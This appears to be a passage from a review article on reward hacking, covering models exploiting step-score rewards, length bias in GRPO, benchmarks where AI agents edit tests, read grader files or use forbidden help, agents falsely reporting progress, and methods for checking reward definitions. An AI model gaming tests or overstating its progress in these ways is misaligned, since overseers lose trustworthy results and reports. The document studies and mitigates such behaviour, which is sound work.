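These scores come from the best version saved during each run. When training on the minimum continued, accuracy dropped sharply at about step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. A process reward model of this type processes text from left to right, so it scores a polite opening before it can detect that no solution follows. This failure occurred in every run that used step scores alone.

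Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score across the five benchmarks to 53.3. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5, so the evidence is stronger for more stable training than for better mathematical ability.

To avoid rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues used a close approximation of the minimum, a weighted average that leans heavily towards the lowest score. With their setting, the sound answer in the table earns 0.64, and writing its first step 21 times raises this to 0.76. Repetition can therefore still raise the total, but never above the highest step score.

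An answer can be correct and still be repetitive. In a run that combined both rewards, with the step scores doubled, some long and highly repetitive answers were correct at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried counting such answers as wrong, but this did not help much because the model learned forms of repetition that their check missed.

### How training changes the length of answers

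An algorithm can favour long or short answers even when the reward does not depend on length. GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm that Çağatan and Zhao used, divides each attempt's influence on the model by the attempt's length in tokens (words and word fragments). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division has opposite effects on correct and incorrect answers.

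Suppose two wrong answers each score 0.5 below their group's average, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 1,000. Training discourages each token of the short answer with a strength of 0.5/200 = 0.0025, five times the 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 applied to each token of the long one. If both answers were correct and scored 0.5 above average, training would instead encourage each token of the short one five times as strongly. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

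GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. If four of eight attempts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the algorithm doubles the differences between attempts. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the algorithm triples them.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In their experiments, ordinary GRPO kept producing longer answers after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in five public implementations of PPO, another common algorithm. The published formula for PPO does not contain this division, so a designer who read only the reward rule and the formula would have missed it.

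DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length contributed to this growth. The division cannot be the whole explanation, because answers also grew longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising.

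Later papers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than one trained only on correct answers, as the theory predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. It also argues that the bias is stronger in GSPO, a later algorithm that weighs whole answers instead of tokens.

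In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212. The change is small and was measured on only 100 problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers tend to be longer under GRPO. However, hard problems probably produce answers that are longer and more often wrong, so a length gap alone does not demonstrate the bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives a more useful symptom, answers that keep getting longer while accuracy stays the same.

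### What a passing test counts

Programming tasks usually come with tests that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A reward for passing them is based on one test run, so it depends on the code, but also on which inputs the tests cover, whether the expected outputs are right, and the state of the files and software used in the run.

Code can therefore pass because it is correct, because it gives the right output only for the tested inputs, or because it has interfered with the test run, as GenProg's candidate did by deleting the stored answers. A misleading pass doesn't require bad intent, since a program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of passing 50 random tests.

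A pass alone does not show which of these happened. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest passes impossible. They used a language model to alter tests from two existing benchmarks to contradict the written tasks. For example, one task asks for a count that should be 2, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions told agents to follow the written task and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass counts as cheating, so the cheating rate equals the pass rate.

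GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of real software repair tasks in which one expected output was wrong, so that a model could pass only by cheating. It passed only 2.9 per cent of short programming problems altered in the same way. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a software task when the original was easier, perhaps because fitting code to a false test also takes some understanding of the software.

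This definition covers some behaviour that many users would forgive. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited a test that it had been explicitly told not to change. The model corrected a false expectation in the test and added a comment explaining why, so it was not passing off wrong code as right.

### Benchmarks that count different things

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. A program checked the record of each run for six categories of exploit, including reading the grader's private files, altering the grader and skipping required steps. A run could be both counted as correct and flagged for an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. Among 50 unflagged runs, Thaman found no missed exploits.

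Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model as R1-Zero but with much less emphasis on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. In 72 per cent of the exploit episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, which often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving.

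*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as cheating if it tries to use forbidden help, even if the attempt fails. Each task makes clear that the user expects independent work, for example by describing a job interview or a competition, and includes a clue that leads to the help. Merely noticing the clue does not count as cheating. The benchmark covers ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, so its score is not a cheating rate in the ordinary sense.

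Phan and colleagues average the ten categories equally. Overall cheating rates ran from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 72 per cent overall, but 100 per cent in creative writing and 0 in software engineering. A software task counts as positive if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt, which raises the rate for agents with more attempts. An agent that cheats in 5 per cent of attempts would cheat at least once in about 19 per cent of tasks if it made four attempts at each.

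*BAITBENCH* (2026) also leaves the honest route open. It gives agents small machine-learning tasks with known shortcuts to a higher score.

| Benchmark | Can the agent succeed honestly? | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | no | passing a test that contradicts the task | 2.9% and 76% for GPT-5 on two sets of tasks |
| Thaman | yes | any logged exploit, even with a correct answer | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
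| *BAITBENCH* | yes | a run that the evaluation judges to be reward hacking | 57.1% of runs across seven agents |
| Phan and colleagues | it appears possible | trying to use forbidden help, even without success | 11.2% to 77.9% across nine agents |

The four benchmarks' cheating rates are not comparable, because the same behaviour can count as cheating under one definition but not another. Phan and colleagues count failed attempts to cheat, but Zhong and colleagues do not. Zhong and colleagues also count an agent that openly corrects a false test as cheating, while Phan and colleagues criticise the use of inconsistent tests because they can prompt such corrections. All four benchmarks also create the opportunity to cheat, so their rates do not estimate how often agents cheat in everyday work.

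The software around a model also matters. Phan and colleagues ran several models both in their makers' own agent software and in a general-purpose alternative. For Muse Spark 1.3, the average rate was 41.6 per cent in its maker's software and 96.6 per cent in the alternative. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence to ask agents to show their ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs.

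Older models sometimes look more honest because they find fewer opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did. They also made less use of the clues they found, so weaker search ability explains only part of the gap.

### How far hardening the tests helps

Developers can harden a test environment by removing the agent's access to anything that affects the score. In Thaman's benchmark, simple measures such as this cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Agents completed as many tasks as before. One model had copied answers from a file that the grader used, but it did the work itself once Thaman blocked its access to the file.

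Zhong and colleagues compared hiding tests from agents with letting agents read the tests but not change them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating, since developers use tests to find their mistakes. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks. It reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code to fit the tests they could see.

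Some models cheated much less when they had another way to end an episode. Normally, an agent facing an impossible task could only keep submitting code, and failed attempts brought feedback and another chance. When Zhong and colleagues let agents report a faulty task to a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

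Stricter instructions take less work, but their effect varies more. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with loose instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest. On software tasks, the rate fell only from 66 to 54 per cent. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by just 6.2 percentage points. Phan and colleagues found that reminders usually helped, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the prompt told it to submit its own work.

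Hardening protects the test run but does not correct mistakes in the tests. If the expected output is wrong, even a perfectly secure run rewards wrong code. Hidden tests have gaps too, though an agent cannot deliberately exploit gaps it cannot see. Technical restrictions alone also cannot enforce some rules. Using a published solution may be legitimate in ordinary software work but forbidden in a job interview, and the developer cannot set file permissions correctly without knowing in advance which use is intended.

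Results from easy tasks can also make an environment look safer than it is. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. A model that can solve a problem can earn the reward without looking for a flaw, so a developer needs to test the hardened environment with problems that the model often fails.

### Agents that grade their own progress

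Some tasks, such as improving a website, have no tests that could be made harder to game. An agent may work through many cycles of changes on such a task, and the simplest arrangement is to let it decide whether each cycle helped and when to stop.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) measured how reliably an agent judges its own progress. The agent edited a sign-up page, and a simulator it had no access to calculated how many visitors would sign up. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 per cent of them the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

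Park and Choi gave the agent a fixed number of cycles, but their result suggests that the same bias would cause problems if the stopping rule relied on the agent's own reports. If the loop continued for as long as the agent reported an improvement, it would never end. If it ended as soon as the agent reported success, it might end after the first cycle, with the page no better than before.

They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's own report, which meant accepting every change, and later changes eroded the agent's best result by 19 per cent. The second used a stronger language model as a judge. It read the full files, the changes and its own past decisions, and was told to reject a change unless the evidence supported it. Of the changes it accepted, 44 per cent made the page worse, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements.

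The last method kept a change only if it increased sign-ups in the simulator, which is a net-change rule applied to the outcome itself. It ended with more sign-ups than self-grading did. The agent benefited even without detailed figures. Sign-ups averaged 110 when it learned only whether each change had passed, and 113 when it also saw the numbers.

The same judge accepted no false progress on a separate task where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. Park and Choi conclude that the judge needed access to the outcome more than it needed greater ability. This fits their results, although the experiment was a small pilot with one agent.

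The simulator also made sign-ups easier to measure than they would be on a real website. It calculated them from features such as the length of the text and the number of steps in the form, and it used the same random numbers in every cycle, so chance could not make a harmful change look like an improvement. A real page that averages 100 sign-ups a week will often get 90 or 110 by chance, so a change that adds three would be hard to detect. If the loop accepts any increase, a change with no effect will pass about half the time.

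Even a perfect measurement does not determine when an agent should stop. If each cycle of a productive loop independently has a 44 per cent chance of bringing an improvement, a rule that stops after three cycles in a row without one would end about 18 per cent (0.56³) of productive loops after their first three cycles. Waiting for six such cycles would reduce the share ended at the start to about 3 per cent, but would waste three more cycles whenever the agent has run out of improvements.

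## Checking a reward definition before and during training

Researchers found most of the exploits described so far by watching a trained agent. They could have found some of them earlier by adding up the reward for a few imaginary episodes. Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a procedure with eight checks for a reward function. They applied it to 19 published papers on self-driving cars, studying ten in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. The other four only give warnings, for example that the reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort, or counts the same damage twice.

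### Ranking whole drives

One check compares the returns of two episodes that nearly everyone would rank in the same order. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. The crash scored higher than staying parked under seven of them. The table gives their estimates for four of the rewards.

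| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City drive in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The city reward gives 1 for each metre of progress along the route, so half of a one-kilometre drive earns 500. The penalties for the collision and the swerve out of the lane total only about 2. Rewarding net progress stops the car from earning reward by circling, but the car still keeps what it earned before the crash.

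Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for some of these figures, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same rankings.

They found another pair of behaviors that a reward failed to rank correctly when they tried to write a progress reward themselves. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before leaving. Passengers would much prefer the second car.

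### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The left-turn reward passes the first comparison, but that shows only that a certain crash scores worse than staying parked. A real driver takes a small risk of crashing on every trip. If a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked earn the same when:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

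The left-turn reward is −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for completing the turn. A successful turn takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A parked car waits out the 20-second time limit and earns −1. Solving for p gives:

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

A car that crashed on 16 turns in every 100 would still score higher than a parked one. The two would score the same if the moving car completed about five turns for each crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so that is about one crash every 110 metres.

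Even the strictest of the nine rewards broke even at about one crash per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine rewards, which was for a racing video game.

To match the drunk teenager's standard, the left-turn reward would need to break even at about 100,000 successful turns per crash. Each successful turn earns 1.8 more than staying parked, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. A penalty that large could keep an untrained car from moving at all.

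The time limit also affects the break-even rate. For intersections where the car's view is blocked, the same paper allowed 60 seconds, three times as long, so a parked car earns −3. If the turn still took 4 seconds, the break-even rate would drop to about two successful turns per crash. The car could then crash much more often and still score better than if it stayed parked, even with the same collision penalty.

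Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every consequence of a drive in money, so that the designer can work out the reward weights instead of guessing them. Some of these prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

### Loops and hints

To look for a loophole, Knox and colleagues take an episode with some undesirable behaviour and change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. A designer can make the same comparison for an imagined loop before any training. On a small grid a program can check every loop, but on a larger problem somebody has to think of the loop first. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already found them and adjusted the reward.

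The check for unsafe shaping separates the parts of the reward that measure a result people want from the parts that only hint at how to get it. The rewards in 13 of the 19 papers included hints, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. A hint can be wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

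Potential-based shaping adds hints to a reward without changing the best policy. Of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, none separated the hints from the objective or discussed any such guarantee. One of them trained a racing car with a reward for staying near the middle of the track. Its designers reported that the car did not take the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle.

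### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the comparison of two episodes to a whole set. A person says which episode in each pair is better, and a program ranks the same pairs by return. If there are no ties, the score is:

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

A score of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and −1 means that they are reversed. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes 10 per cent of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. That is more than the parked car's 0, though most people would rather leave the car parked. The rankings agree on the other five pairs of these four options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or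 about 0.67.

The score weights every pair equally, so a reward can score well and still get the most important pair wrong. The episodes also need to be varied, because similar ones may not reveal a fault that occurs in other situations.

Eleven practitioners tested the score by choosing between pairs of rewards for a small grid task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the scores. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

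Designing a reward is harder than choosing between existing ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and the other five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the second group.

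The groups were very small. With five people, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. One more working reward in that group would have roughly halved the difference. The score did not save much work either, since people who saw it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

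### Designing by trial and error

The people who designed the rewards in eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen them, and all had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they liked the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how this process affects the reward. Its 30 participants, who all had experience with reinforcement learning and were mostly graduate students, had an hour to train the best agent they could.

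The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes hungry whenever it stops eating, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

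A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct and easy to write, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed this check. Only 47 per cent also passed when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53 per cent of participants had submitted a reward that did not encode the task.

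One participant set the reward at −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. An agent that does this earns 0.3 on at least nine steps in ten, so it averages at least 0.17 per step even if the other steps earn −1.

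Suppose instead that the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid. On a successful trip, the agent earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, earns about 10 in total for eating until thirst returns, and loses about 8 on the way back. The total is between 4 and 5 over 28 steps, or about 0.15 per step. On about six trips in ten (1 − 0.9⁹), the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

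Booth and colleagues trace many of these faults to a common habit of judging each state separately. When choosing reward values, 83 per cent of participants considered how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. The marker rule on the toy track also looks fine to a designer who considers one step at a time.

Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm or setting. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did, then repeated the ranking with the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Agents trained on one of the rewards spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes when they used DDQN, but only 107 when they used A2C. The gap was smaller in 30 further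 runs, but still large.

They report the same problem among the participants. Of 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they chose with at least one of three standard algorithms. This count probably overstates the problem, because "clearly better" meant a gain of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and most participants had several discarded rewards that could meet that threshold. Some of the losses were large, though. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the one they submitted scored 1,031.

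How well an agent trains is weak evidence of whether its reward is correct. Ranking whole episodes avoids this problem because it involves no training. Knox and colleagues still see trial and error as useful for tuning hints that are separate from the objective, and for changing the objective after an agent's behaviour has shown that the designer wanted something else.

### Counting the gap exactly

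In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment where the gap between the proxy and the true objective can be measured exactly. A cleaning robot has 40 steps on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can pick up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy counts the squares where a cheap sensor detects no dirt, so it goes up by 1 when the robot picks up a patch or covers it. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

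Before training, Osei wrote two simple policies and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid the dirt ended with an average of 24.0 clean-looking squares and delivered 0 patches to the bin. The policy that used the bin ended with 23.9 clean-looking squares and delivered 3.6 patches. The test showed that the proxy did not favor putting dirt in the bin over hiding it.

Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. In every episode:

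proxy total = true total + cost total

The proof considers what can happen to each patch.

| What happens to the patch | Proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot takes it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up and still has it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same must hold for the totals over the four patches. The robot can carry only one patch at a time, so a single penalty at the end covers everything it has failed to deliver.

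An agent trained on the proxy alone covered two patches and delivered none. Another agent, trained on the proxy minus twice the cost, delivered two and covered none. The other two patches were left unresolved. Osei writes that this second agent never picked up dirt without delivering it, but its recorded cost was 1 and it had covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode carrying a patch. The reported scores also conflict, because both agents finished with 23 clean-looking squares but had proxy totals of 2 and 3.

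The equation also shows that Osei had to know enough in advance to compute the true reward, because subtracting the cost once from the proxy leaves exactly that reward. Osei stresses that the agent never received the true reward during training, but the penalty supplied the same information in another form. A designer who can detect every covered patch and every undelivered load could count deliveries instead. The method would be more useful for a task where cheating is easier to measure than success, but the designer would still have to know every way of cheating.

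Discounting weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 20 steps after the robot picks up a patch counts as only about 0.7, less than the reward of 1 for the pickup. Delivering the dirt is still better, but picking it up and never delivering it still gives a positive total reward.

The comparison between the two agents does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because only the penalised agent learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. It also trained for 800 episodes, while the proxy-only agent trained for 500. In an earlier version, the penalised agent gradually lost the demonstrations from its memory and its true performance fell back towards the proxy-only agent's, so the penalty was not enough by itself. Both agents were trained and tested on one fixed layout, and Osei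 makes no claim about other layouts.

Osei proposes a stricter, untested version that would end an episode or block further cheating once the cost reached a limit K. The true reward could then fall at most K below the proxy. With K = 1, a robot that made all four patches disappear from the sensor must have delivered at least three.

### Reading the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer will make mistakes. Its agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered.

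The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the training environment. For each possible true reward, it estimates how likely the designer was to write the reward they did:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is the true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. A higher β means the agent assumes a more careful designer.

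Suppose the written reward gives each square of lava a value of 0. The training environment had no lava, so true values of −10, 0 and 10 per square all fit the evidence equally well. A direct route crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes four extra steps, each of which reduces the reward by 1. In the worst case, crossing the lava reduces the reward by 20, so a cautious agent takes the detour. If the lava is harmless, the detour earns the agent 4 less than the direct route would have.

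The same reasoning can help with a misleading sensor. If two sensors always agreed in training, the training data doesn't show which one the designer meant the agent to rely on. When the sensors later disagree, the agent heads for a target that both sensors detect.

The method helps much less when a loop already earns reward in the training environment. In CoastRunners, the boat circled to collect points in the game the researchers had chosen for training. An agent that assumed they had chosen the score well would take the circling as a sign of what they wanted.

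Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many of their participants' rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones. But 17 per cent of the rewards failed in the easy layouts too, where the method assumes the designer did fairly well.

### Using human judgement instead

A designer can also leave out the formula and ask people which behaviour they prefer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that shows a person two short video clips of an agent and asks which is closer to the goal. The system fits a reward to the answers. In the usual model, if the fitted rewards of the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the chance that the person prefers the first clip is:

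e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A reward fitted to people's judgments should give the same value to two clips that people can't tell apart. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people judging it saw only one camera view. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Hovering there is much easier than grasping, and the fitted reward gave the robot no reason to learn the harder skill. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

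Collecting more answers from the same camera would not have solved this. Muslimani and colleagues proved that one method of fitting a reward can tolerate wrong answers, as long as people are more likely to be right than wrong about every pair of clips. That condition plausibly holds for careless mistakes, but a misleading camera angle makes most people wrong about the same clips.

Goals and logical rules are other alternatives to a numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared many such formats and found that none was both easy to optimise and able to express everything the others could. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested people who were not AI experts and found that they strongly preferred to specify goals but did equally well with rewards.

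### Whether patching ever ends

Some repairs to a reward definition last. After Whidden raised the novelty threshold in Pokémon Red, the agent stopped watching the flowers and explored the map. In the eight-cell boat race, a penalty for backing out of an arrow tile removes the loop. These examples suggest that a careful definition can be enough for a bounded task. In their post on CoastRunners, Clark and Amodei also say that imperfect measures often work well.

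Other repairs only lead to the next exploit, as may have happened with the StarCraft agents. Dharna and colleagues describe a longer series of exploits from an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The playground had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them move themselves without touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers should not trust a new objective even after extensive testing.

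The reward for hiding and finding was reasonable throughout. Most of the faults were in the simulated physics, so even a perfect reward definition would not have prevented them. The most important factor is whether the designer can list everything that might happen in an episode. Nobody could do this for a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps, although Osei could for a patch of dirt.

Careful definition therefore seems sufficient for tasks where such a list is possible, but even these tasks are harder than they look. Hungry Thirsty had as few as 16 squares and its reward needed only four numbers, yet about half of the experienced participants got it wrong. For richer tasks, a designer should expect more exploits, especially as agents improve. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks sometimes switched suddenly to harmful behaviour that smaller ones had shown no sign of.

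### A checklist

1. Write down the result you want, and keep it separate from any hints. Almost all of Booth and colleagues' participants added hints to a task that didn't need them, and about half ended up with an incorrect reward.
2. Specify the discount factor, the length of a step, the time limit and everything that ends an episode. In the left-turn task, a longer time limit alone lowered the break-even rate from about five successful turns per crash to two.
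3. Calculate the total reward for success, failure, doing nothing and the best loop you can think of. Comparing just two episodes exposed seven of the nine driving rewards.
4. Calculate the failure rate at which trying and doing nothing earn the same. None of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk teenager.
5. Ask someone who knows the task to rank a varied set of episodes, and compare their ranking with the reward's. Seeing this comparison as a score raised practitioners' correct choices from 65 to 93 per cent.
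6. Write one honest policy and one that cheats, and score both. Osei's two policies differed by only 0.1 on the proxy.
7. Train with more than one algorithm and discount factor, and judge the results by a measure that the agent isn't trained on. Booth and colleagues found a reward that worked well with DDQN and hardly at all with A2C.
8. Watch complete episodes, from more than one angle if a camera is involved. People who saw the robot hand from one side thought it was grasping the object.
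9. Repeat the checks after every repair and whenever you train a more capable agent. The hide-and-seek teams found new exploits after the researchers had enclosed the playground.
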